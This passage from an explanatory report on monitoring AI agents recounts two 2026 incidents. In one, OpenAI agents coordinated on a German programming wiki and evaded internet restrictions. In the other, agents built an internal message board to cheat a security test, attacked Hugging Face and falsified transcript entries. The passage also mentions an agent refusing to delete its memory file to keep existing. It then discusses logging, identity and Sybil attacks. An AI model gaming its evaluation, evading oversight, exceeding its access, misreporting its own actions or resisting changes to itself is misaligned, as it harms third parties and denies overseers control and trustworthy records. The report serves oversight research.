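Pooling records shortens the delay only if somebody examines them. In two incidents of 2026, agents run by OpenAI set up message boards that nobody at the company had planned. One was on a public wiki, where anyone could read the messages but not the reasoning behind them. The other was inside OpenAI's systems, where the company had both the messages and the reasoning. In each case, agents got round OpenAI's restrictions on their internet access. OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so it held two of the four observers' positions.

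### A German wiki from May to September

DSEWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) is an old site for German-speaking programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). De Marzo and colleagues later studied how agents choose pages on the same wiki. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed what had happened there. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison's (2026) summary of their report.

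| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on the practice page of another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and begins deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the order in which the moderator is deleting pages and start making backup copies |
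| 22 June | Activity stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| Late August | The researchers find the pages |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report, and Reuters breaks the story |

The late-August date is from the Reuters story, which Common Dreams quotes at length.

The agents were taking a test in several rounds. The German news agency dpa explains in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that they had to find information on the web, with far less time from the second round on, and that some received questions other agents had already answered. So an agent that posted its answers saved later agents time. The agents almost certainly responded to one another. Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* describes one case in which an agent posted a tip on 20 June and another wrote 14 minutes later that the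 tip had worked.

In the busiest week, the agents made about 1.3 edits per minute, day and night. The moderator could not delete pages as fast as the agents wrote them. Some agents posed as an administrator by using a username almost identical to the administrator's.

Counts of the posts differ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages on DSEWiki under 3,700 self-chosen names, SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, and Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits. Centrum.cz says the counts differ because the 15,000 edits were on DSEWiki alone, while the 18,000 posts were on public wikis more generally, but Ars Technica and dpa place all 18,000 on DSEWiki. The number of names is also an unreliable estimate of the number of agents, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

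The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* dates the incident to 24 May 2026, the day of the first posts on DSEWiki. Two entries in the OECD's incident monitor, which uses summaries written by AI, have the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives spring 2024. Anyone counting incidents from the monitor could mistake one event in 2026 for two earlier ones.

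### Linking the agents to OpenAI

Ars Technica reports that the researchers had to make educated guesses on some points, including whether the agents came from OpenAI. They had three kinds of evidence about the agents' origin before the company confirmed it.

The most obvious clue was the account names, roughly half of which referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Anyone can choose such a name, and agents on this wiki had imitated an administrator's name. The names alone therefore prove only that whoever chose them had heard of OpenAI. But a hoax seems unlikely, because the hoaxer would have had to keep it up for thousands of edits on a site that hardly anyone read.

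The network addresses are harder to fake. Centrum.cz reports that 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computing power. But Azure has many customers, so an Azure address identifies the server's owner, not its user. Suppose OpenAI's agents would almost always post from Azure, and the chance that another operator's agents would do so is one in five. The addresses would then make the odds that OpenAI was the operator about five times higher. Thousands of edits would not raise the odds further, because a single operator's choice of cloud provider would have determined nearly all the addresses.

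Of the three, only the timing of the shutdown bears on what OpenAI knew. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities connected with known OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably learned what was happening and shut the agents down. This is weak evidence on its own, since a test can end on schedule and curious employees can visit a site that another company's agents are using. The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July means either the shutdown was incomplete or OpenAI later started other agents that could reach the wiki.

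Together, the three made OpenAI by far the most likely source, and the company then confirmed that the agents were its own. A company has little reason to falsely admit to something like this, so the confirmation settles who ran the agents. But dpa notes that OpenAI did not comment on the details. Its statement doesn't establish when the company found out, how the agents came to choose this wiki, or who was behind similar posts elsewhere.

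Willison suggests one explanation for how the agents chose the wiki. They may have been in training at the time, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Later agents could then have started with a tendency to visit the wiki without having read anything there. The earlier agents would have influenced them through the model itself, which the wiki's records would not show. Only OpenAI could check this, by testing whether a newly started copy of the model visits the wiki unprompted.

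### What each observer of the wiki had

The moderator noticed the agents nine days after their first posts, earlier than anyone else is known to have. The site usually got about two edits a year, so the volume alone was enough warning. But an edit history doesn't show what task an agent is working on or whether other sites have the same problem, and the moderator treated the posts as spam and deleted the pages. The wiki's software kept the deleted text, and the researchers later used it to rebuild the pages. If deletion had been permanent, the cleanup would have destroyed much of the evidence.

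OpenAI could have seen the agents' instructions and reasoning as well as their posts. Either it failed to notice the posts for about four weeks or it noticed and did not stop them. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company how it had missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites.

It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident. Willison quotes the Reuters story, in which unnamed sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks before publication and some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team discouraged an investigation. If employees did stop the agents on 22 June, someone at the company knew more than ten weeks before the report came out. Both accounts could be true if the people who ended the test did not treat it as an incident to report to their superiors.

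On the day of publication, OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). A day later, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. According to Nolan, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for deciding what to report. No US law required disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so regulators may have known about the incident before the public did.

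Outsiders could have read the wiki at any time, but they had no reason to visit it. The four researchers found it because they were looking for stray agents. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a language model from another company, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. They found the pages about two months after the last burst of edits.

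Finding more sites became much easier once the researchers published their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he was sharing new sites within a few hours. A group of volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. The four researchers added ten sites to their own report. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report.

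These posts were harder to attribute. Most of the volunteers' sites had only a few posts, and Axios notes that most had not been traced to any company and that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. Resemblance to the DSEWiki posts helps find candidates, but anyone could imitate those posts after publication.

Larger platforms can examine their own logs. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that here too the site's operator discovered the activity, not the company whose agents were apparently responsible.

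### A message board inside OpenAI

The second incident took place in July, and most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from three outside investigators. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine its records, and they published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

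On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they noticed signs of other agents in a system they all used, and that evening one of them set up a message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

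These agents coordinated through explicit requests and assignments. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and investigators found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have hoped that its files would help them understand how the test's scoring program worked. On 11 July, when the attack was accelerating, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

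Agents from another developer have behaved somewhat similarly. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents in separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files in a public code repository for later agents.

Hugging Face, the outside platform in this case, reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs and recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to Steptoe. It could see from those logs what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI had the messages in which the agents planned the intrusion.

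OpenAI ran every agent and controlled the system that held the message board, so it could have combined all the records. The Office of Representative Casar wrote to the company that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that OpenAI had let the evaluations continue both times. MindStudio's *OpenAI Agents Built a Secret Message Board to Cheat a Security Test*, a software vendor's account of a talk by two OpenAI researchers, adds that OpenAI's security team had found and deleted an earlier message board around 4 July. If that second-hand account is right, the company knew its agents could make a message board about four days before the new one appeared.

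In this incident, a single transcript could have revealed the problem, contrary to the argument that collective effects stay hidden because each agent's record looks ordinary. One agent's reasoning on discovering the board included the words "We've found other agents!", and anyone who read that transcript would have known that the isolation had failed. But such a transcript would have been hard to find early. If OpenAI had started 30,000 agents, the first 50 on the board would have been one in 600, and a reviewer who read 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 15% chance of picking one of theirs. By the end, the 1,200 participants would have been one in 25, and the chance would have been about 98%. The transcripts were extremely long, so reading even 100 carefully would have been a large job.

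OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its statement of 26 August, attributed the attack mainly to a capable research model used only inside the company. Nine days later, the public learned about DSEWiki from outsiders. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

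### What the reconstruction took

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, which also paid for other work, such as experiments.

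Even with this access, the investigators at first thought the name of the board's main organiser referred to a phase in one of the agents' projects, and they learned of the mistake only on their third visit. Their earlier datasets were also incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader set after the investigators pointed this out. The final data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity, and many of the times are reconstructions.

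The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. Where they explained why, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. They apparently weren't trying to deceive human investigators, but an investigator who trusted the transcripts completely would still have been misled.

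The terms of the investigation imposed other limits. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had investigated the attack. The company could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement during drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings.

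Critics doubted that such an investigation could be independent. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they would want to stay on good terms with the company. He called for dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they need. Wijk and colleagues could see the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI had decided to show it to them. The researchers on the wiki had needed nobody's permission, but they could not see the reasoning of the agents there.

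## What monitoring would require

In both incidents, investigators pieced together what the agents had done from records that nobody had designed for the purpose. Noticing coordination or drift while it is still going on takes more preparation. Suppose a forum post describes a way round a slow test, and over the following weeks the coding agents that share a repository start to skip tests more often. To notice the change, trace it to the post and stop it, someone would need:

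1. records of what agents did, with reliable times
2. a way to link one agent's actions on different platforms
3. a baseline from before the change
4. measures of the whole population
5. a detector that can tell a real change from normal variation
6. people or systems able to work out what an alarm means
7. someone with the authority to act on it

Different parties can supply different items, but one missing item can make the others useless.

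### The 2024 proposal and its adoption

The usual starting point is the proposal by Chan and colleagues to combine agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a header on its request to a website. It might show only that an agent sent the request, or it might identify the particular agent and come with an "agent card" listing its tools, its goals and the people responsible for it.

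Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them. It doesn't have to store anything, much as a messaging app can filter out abuse without keeping the chats. However, it catches only what it can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a spending limit. Chan and colleagues also want monitors to combine information from several agents, for instance to flag sellers whose prices move together. But a monitor can't calculate a correlation from a single action, so it would have to keep at least some running totals.

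Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to outlast the agent, because its effects can appear after it has stopped. If an operator starts a new agent with the old one's memory, an investigator has to join the two logs.

Companies have since adopted parts of this, mainly the parts that cover one agent at a time. Reid and colleagues mention Web Bot Auth, which lets agents identify themselves in web requests. In January 2026, Mastercard launched an agent payment service in Australia that lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer see that an agent made the purchase. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires logs of an agent's whole chain of actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such logs, all published since 2024. It also cites a Deloitte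 survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature model for governing them.

Monitoring of whole populations of agents has made much less progress. Reid and colleagues write that the infrastructure for it does not yet exist in open environments, where agents interact without a shared authority.

### Records that investigators can join

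Reliable timestamps matter because a cause has to come before its effect. Suppose an agent posts the shortcut at 12:00 and another agent uses it at 12:01, but the forum's clock is two minutes fast. The forum will record the post at 12:02, and an investigator will wrongly conclude that it can't have influenced the second agent. Even an error of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of events on Moltbook, where half of the replies in the first week came within five seconds.

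Linking an agent's actions across platforms shows which agents could have been influenced. Suppose 200 of the repository's 1,000 agents read the post, and their rate of skipped tests rises from 5% to 7.5%. The average for all 1,000 rises only to 5.5%. By the earlier calculation of detection delays, an observer tracking the overall average would need about 2.7 days to notice the rise, while one who could pick out the 200 readers would need about 14 hours. Comparing readers with non-readers would also give stronger evidence that the post was the cause. The observer has to know which forum and repository accounts belong to the same agent, but not who operates it.

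Wang and colleagues compare logging systems by what they capture, including messages between agents, inputs and results, times, stated reasoning and permissions. They conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. A log might list every command an agent ran but omit the text it had just read, including the forum post. The same entry can also mean different things in logs with identical formats. "Done" might mean that the tests passed in one company's log, but only that the agent had finished trying in another's.

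An agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions, given that agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. One solution is to record an agent's requests outside its own program, where they reach a tool or another system. When several organisations contribute logs, Reid and colleagues suggest that each cryptographically sign its own. A signature commits the organisation to its account and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove that the logged action took place.

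### Baselines and measures of the population

Detecting gradual drift requires a fixed baseline from before the drift began. Suppose a detector compares each week with the previous one and raises an alarm if the rate of skipped tests has risen by at least 10%. If the rate grows by 1% a week, it will be about 68% higher after a year without ever triggering the alarm. Comparing each week with the same early period would avoid this.

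A baseline from the agents' early period may be abnormal, as it was for the agents that failed to express their assigned values from the first conversation, so it helps to keep a second baseline from copies of the agents running in isolation. It also helps to keep a dated copy of every instruction file. When Moltbook's daily posts fell by 48% around 1 March, the redesigned checklist was an obvious possible cause, but only to someone who knew about the redesign.

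An observer also needs to measure the population in several ways, because each measure misses some changes and can move for harmless reasons.

| Measure | Possible warning | Harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs | Unrelated agents start giving the same excuse for skipping tests | Many operators have switched to the same new model |
| Concentration of activity | A few accounts write most of the advice | Other accounts have become less active |
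| Reply structure | Each comment draws more replies than before | The platform now notifies agents of replies |
| Rate of rule-breaking | Agents skip 5.5% of tests instead of 5% | Careful agents have left |

One way to measure concentration is to square each account's share of the posts, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally active accounts that would produce the same concentration. In the Moltbook sample from June to September, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts. Their squared shares add up to at least about 0.027, the total if all ten were equally active, so the forum was at least as concentrated as one with 37 equally active accounts. In the viral phase, the ten busiest accounts wrote only 6% of the posts, so the equivalent number was at most about 2,800. The number of registered accounts, which was in the thousands, would not have shown how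 few accounts later dominated the forum.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The detectors discussed so far react after behaviour has changed. Researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for earlier signals that a system is approaching a tipping point. Some systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach it, a pattern called critical slowing down. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares the system to a ball in a well that gradually flattens, so the ball takes longer to return after each push.

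The loop equation shows why this happens. Let x be the deviation from normal, and let e be random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Each round keeps a fraction g of the previous deviation and adds new noise. If V is the variance of x once it has settled, then V = g²V + σ², so

V = σ² / (1 − g²)

The correlation between one round and the next is g. Both therefore rise as the gain approaches 1.

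| Loop gain | Rounds until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 σ² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 σ² |

On a platform for agents, x might be the number of requests waiting for a service. If the queue cleared ten minutes after a brief outage in January but took forty minutes after a similar one in March, the gain may have risen. Without outages to compare, an observer can look for growing swings in x and a rising correlation between successive readings. For a gain of g and n rounds of data, the standard error of the correlation is roughly √((1 − g²)/n), so distinguishing a gain of 0.95 from one of 0.90 takes about 300 rounds, or six days if there is a round every half-hour.

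The signals have often failed in practice. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested them on honeybee colonies, which can collapse abruptly. In mathematical models of a colony, recovery slows as the death rate of foraging bees approaches the level at which the colony dies out. In simulations with random noise, the researchers found that detecting this slowdown required longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have.

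Some temperature records from real hives showed the expected trends, but these did little to separate the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly. Part of the problem was that hive temperature is an imperfect indicator of a colony's strength. The number of waiting requests could be an equally imperfect indicator of trouble among agents.

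Proverbio and colleagues explain that noise that persists from one reading to the next can look like slow recovery and cause a false alarm. On a forum, a news story that occupies agents for several days would create this kind of noise. They also describe how warnings are missed when a sudden shock pushes the system past its tipping point, or when conditions change too fast for the signal to build up. The signal can also come too late to be useful. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has both fast and slow parts, the fast parts can hide the weakening until the tipping point is very near. A queue that clears in seconds might therefore look healthy while agents' shared habits slowly become unstable.

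Some collective changes among agents should give no such warning, even in theory. In the naming game with random copying, the gain is 1 from the start, so monitoring cannot detect it approaching 1.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most directly relevant to agents, a simulated community that began with 25 GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in three factories and had to consume about one unit of resources a day to stay in the simulation. They could also give each other resources or attack each other. The researchers instructed some of the agents to give little weight to benevolence, a concern for the welfare of those close to them. The average population changed abruptly when about 25% of the agents had this instruction. When the instruction was to value power, the abrupt change came at around 75%. The study tested only shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%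 and 100%, so these tipping points are approximate.

Zhang and colleagues also apply an autocorrelation test to the community, but they set the share of agents with a given value separately for each run. The theory of early warnings is about a single system whose conditions change slowly. To test whether the signals work for agents, experimenters would have to raise the share gradually during a run, and do the same in control communities, stopping well short of the tipping point. They could then count how often the signals appeared in each group.

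### People who can interpret an alarm and act

If twenty independent measures each give a false alarm on one day in a hundred, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18% of days, or about 66 days a year. When an alarm reports a jump in similarity, someone has to decide whether it comes from copying, a new model or a news story. Three investigators spent six days on site doing this kind of analysis for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

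Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many decisions begin to approve things by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload. If the agents produce more than the reviewers can handle, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or hire more reviewers. It can also slip known failures into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, because without such a test it doesn't know whether they would recognise a real alarm.

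Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or undo what it has done. OpenAI's security systems reportedly flagged suspicious activity twice before the July attack, but the evaluations continued. The moderator of the German wiki did act on the problem for weeks but could only delete the pages and had no way to stop the agents that wrote them.

### The Australian framework

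No single organisation can meet all of these requirements when agents from many operators share a platform. The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 sets out who could apply which controls. It offers a selection of options without prescribing any, and most of the population-level controls are still unproven in practice.

| Situation | What the organisation running an agent can do | What shared bodies can do |
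|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Log whole chains of actions, name an owner for each agent, test the agents together | Develop standards for testing groups of agents, and a way to share failures that organisations discover internally |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Check its own agents' messages and reasoning, require human approval for major commitments | Require incident reports and joint tests, run shared logs and population-level monitoring, pause activity automatically |
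| Open environment | Treat unknown agents as untrusted, cap its own agents' actions and spending, adopt voluntary identity standards | Build public registries and monitoring, most of which do not exist yet |

Reid and colleagues recognise that an organisation may not want to find a problem. If pricing agents collude, their operators earn more at customers' expense, so a seller has little reason to search its own agents' reasoning for signs of collusion. They conclude that the shared rules must require every participant to monitor its agents and pass on the results.

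In open environments, several controls are still unavailable. No authority can issue identities to every agent or force them all to shut down, and no operator can halt a failure spreading across several platforms. Stock exchanges have known for decades how to pause trading, but an operator that triggered a pause across independent websites might be liable for the losses, and no standards body has brought operators together to agree on rules. The agents also don't all interact through one platform where someone could see a few of them gaining influence over the rest.

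Moltbook falls between the framework's categories. Its owner could suspend accounts and do much of the monitoring that the framework expects of a shared body, but only for what agents do on the site.

### A precedent from the stock market

US regulators faced a similar problem after the flash crash of 2010. Traders had sent orders to many exchanges, each exchange had its own records, and the official report took nearly five months. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records each order for a listed share or option from the moment a broker receives it, through every change, cancellation and transfer, to the final trade. A code for each customer links their orders across brokers. Exchanges must also keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the national standard, and brokers within 50 milliseconds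 for most electronic events.

The consolidated audit trail took more than a decade to build. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. The part that holds customer information came fully into force in 2024. In 2016, the SEC estimated that the trail would cost the industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run and report to. Existing reporting already cost about $1.6 billion a year. By the mid-2020s, the central database alone had an annual budget of roughly $250 million.

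Critics of the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail objected to its cost and to the collection of data on millions of investors not suspected of wrongdoing. The SEC dropped the requirement to report social security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. A lawsuit filed in Texas in 2024 challenged the trail as an unconstitutional search. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the trail, partly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass all of their share of the costs to brokers. The court did not rule on whether the SEC may operate the trail.

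The trail shows that regulators can link records from competing companies, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Brokers must register, a few types of event cover nearly everything they do, and a regulator can fine those that fail to report. Agents on the open web have no equivalent of registration, and their actions range from editing a page to running a laboratory instrument. Brokers have until the following morning to report, so investigators use the trail to reconstruct crashes. Separate circuit breakers are used to stop crashes by halting trading when prices fall too far.

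### Objections to monitoring

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that when agents do people's shopping, correspondence and paperwork, records about the agents also contain information about those people. They propose limiting the detail and number of records each party can get. Many population measures need only daily totals. Suppose each repository agent makes at most 20 changes a day. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 28 to the total would mask any one agent's contribution under a standard form of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much a published figure can reveal. An increase from 1,000 untested changes to 1,100 would still be visible. The guarantee weakens as the operator publishes more totals, and it doesn't help an investigator who needs to follow one agent across platforms. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator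 approve each request.

Monitoring could also give its operators a great deal of power. A government could use the records to watch dissidents, and a developer could use them to study its competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who gets access. This would spread control more widely, though a trust would still depend on developers to hand over complete records. Refusing to collect anything wouldn't remove the existing imbalance, because developers already hold many of these records. Outsiders could study the July attack, for example, only on OpenAI's terms.

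The cost objection is strongest against keeping complete records. Chan and colleagues want the amount of detail to depend on the risk, so an agent that trades shares would be monitored more closely than one that sorts recipes. Sampling also saves money but slows detection. If the repository's observer kept the records of only a tenth of the agents, the wait of 2.7 days would become 27. That delay may be acceptable for slow drift, but monitoring this slow would be useless against a loop that doubles every few minutes.

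Strict monitoring may also drive agents and operators elsewhere. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own hardware, and Chan and colleagues note that someone could combine systems from several companies so that no single company sees enough to be concerned. They suggest that companies that rent out computing power could watch for very large deployments, since these are hard to hide. A few hundred agents on privately owned machines would escape that check. They would still leave traces on any platform they used, so the platform's records would be the main evidence of what they had done together.

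## Verified identity and shared context

Traces are hard to interpret without knowing which of them come from the same agent, and for software "the same agent" can mean several things. Suppose an operator runs an agent called Otter that answers questions on a forum. He copies Otter's files to a second computer and runs both copies. He then renames the second copy, switches it to another company's model, and replaces its memory file with one from a friend's agent. The second copy still has Otter's operator and perhaps its forum account, but its name, model and memory are different.

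OpenClaw agents are easy to alter in this way. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a handful of OpenClaw agents. Each agent could edit the text files that held its name, persona, instructions and memory. When a researcher pressed one agent to delete its memory file, it refused, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". Another agent argued that losing a memory file is not the same as ceasing to exist.

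Standards bodies have not settled this either. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and whether it should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation. For someone investigating a group of agents, the best choice depends on what they want to find out.

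### Four things an identifier can name

| Identifier for the | Still the same after | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A restart, a new name or a new memory file | Could these agents be alike because they share a model? |
| Instance | A new name | Had this agent read the post before it acted? |
| Account | A restart or a change of model | Which posts came from the same login? |
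| Operator | All of these changes | Who can stop the agent and answer for it? |

The instance is the hardest to identify. A restart replaces one running copy with another, but the new copy may load the old one's memory and so still be influenced by everything the old one read. An investigator would want an identifier for each run and a record of the files it loaded.

On the Moltbook forum, one person could register any number of agents. Days after the forum opened, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. If a hundred accounts praised a post, readers would need a reliable operator identifier, not just account names, to tell whether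 the accounts belonged to a hundred people or to one.

The average of 88 accounts per owner is a poor guide to how many a typical owner had. If one person had registered 500,000 of the accounts, the others would have averaged 59. Many accounts may also have had no recorded owner, since most registered agents still had no verified link to a human in October.

A Moltbook post from the site's first few days, before 1 February, is weak evidence that the named account wrote it. The database exposed every agent's token, a secret string the agent sends to show which account it is using. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls such a token effectively an agent's proof of identity, and anyone who copied one could post as that agent. Wiz also edited an existing post without logging in. Wiz does not report that anyone else used these gaps, the last of which Moltbook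 closed on 1 February.

The opposite problem arises when one agent uses several names. Agents chose their own names on DSEWiki, so verifying their operator would have identified OpenAI immediately but would not have distinguished its agents from each other. In one case, a tip was posted under one name, and a post under another name reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. Only an identifier for each instance, which OpenAI would have had to supply, could have ruled out that one agent wrote both posts.

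When many operators run the same model, verifying their identities can even mislead observers. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These agents' replies repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the company's service. If a thousand people ran agents on that service, all thousand agents might fail to discuss the same news story. An observer who had verified that the operators were unrelated might well suspect an agreement to avoid it, whereas a model identifier would suggest the real cause.

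Few Moltbook agents name their model, and nobody checks the claims of those that do. A developer could confirm that its model wrote a text if the model ran on the developer's own servers. For a model that people download and run themselves, the only evidence is usually the operator's claim.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many identities to pass for many independent parties. The standard analysis is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns peer-to-peer systems, where strangers' computers store each other's files or do each other's calculations. For protection, these systems give the same job to several computers, but this fails if one person secretly controls all of them.

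Douceur asks how a participant could tell that two strangers on a network are different parties when no trusted authority vouches for them. The only direct way is to set a task that one party could not do alone. For example, a forum could require every account to solve a puzzle that takes a cheap laptop a minute. But an operator with 500 times the laptop's computing power could support 500 accounts in the same time.

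That limit holds only if the forum tests all accounts at the same moment. Otherwise the operator can use one computer to solve the puzzle for any number of accounts in turn. Moltbook's puzzle has this weakness because each agent solves it when it posts.

The forum could instead ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for it, an operator who gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an operator with one cheap laptop can get many accounts accepted if members test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members. The operator can present a different account to each group of five and solve each group's puzzles in turn, which gives it 200 accounts, each vouched for by five honest members.

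Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. A company that issues certificates can serve as the authority, but some systems rely instead on the organisations that allocate internet addresses, or on manufacturers that build a secret key into each device. The designers of these systems sometimes don't realise how much depends on that authority.

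A platform may not need to prevent every false identity. Suppose a vote is safe as long as fewer than a third of the accounts are hostile. If each hostile operator has ten accounts and everyone else has one, the vote becomes unsafe once about one operator in 21 is hostile. A fee per account would reduce the number of extra accounts. At $10 each, a thousand would cost $10,000, which would stop most spammers but probably not someone trying to move a market.

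Even a perfect authority would not give a group of agents the protection it was meant to give peer-to-peer systems. Asking several computers to do the same job works because unrelated computers seldom make the same mistake. But ten verified operators may all run the same model. If their agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the variance formula from the overload example, the ten agents are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent agents.

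### Signed requests

The most developed design for identifying agents on the web is a way of signing their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set it out for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

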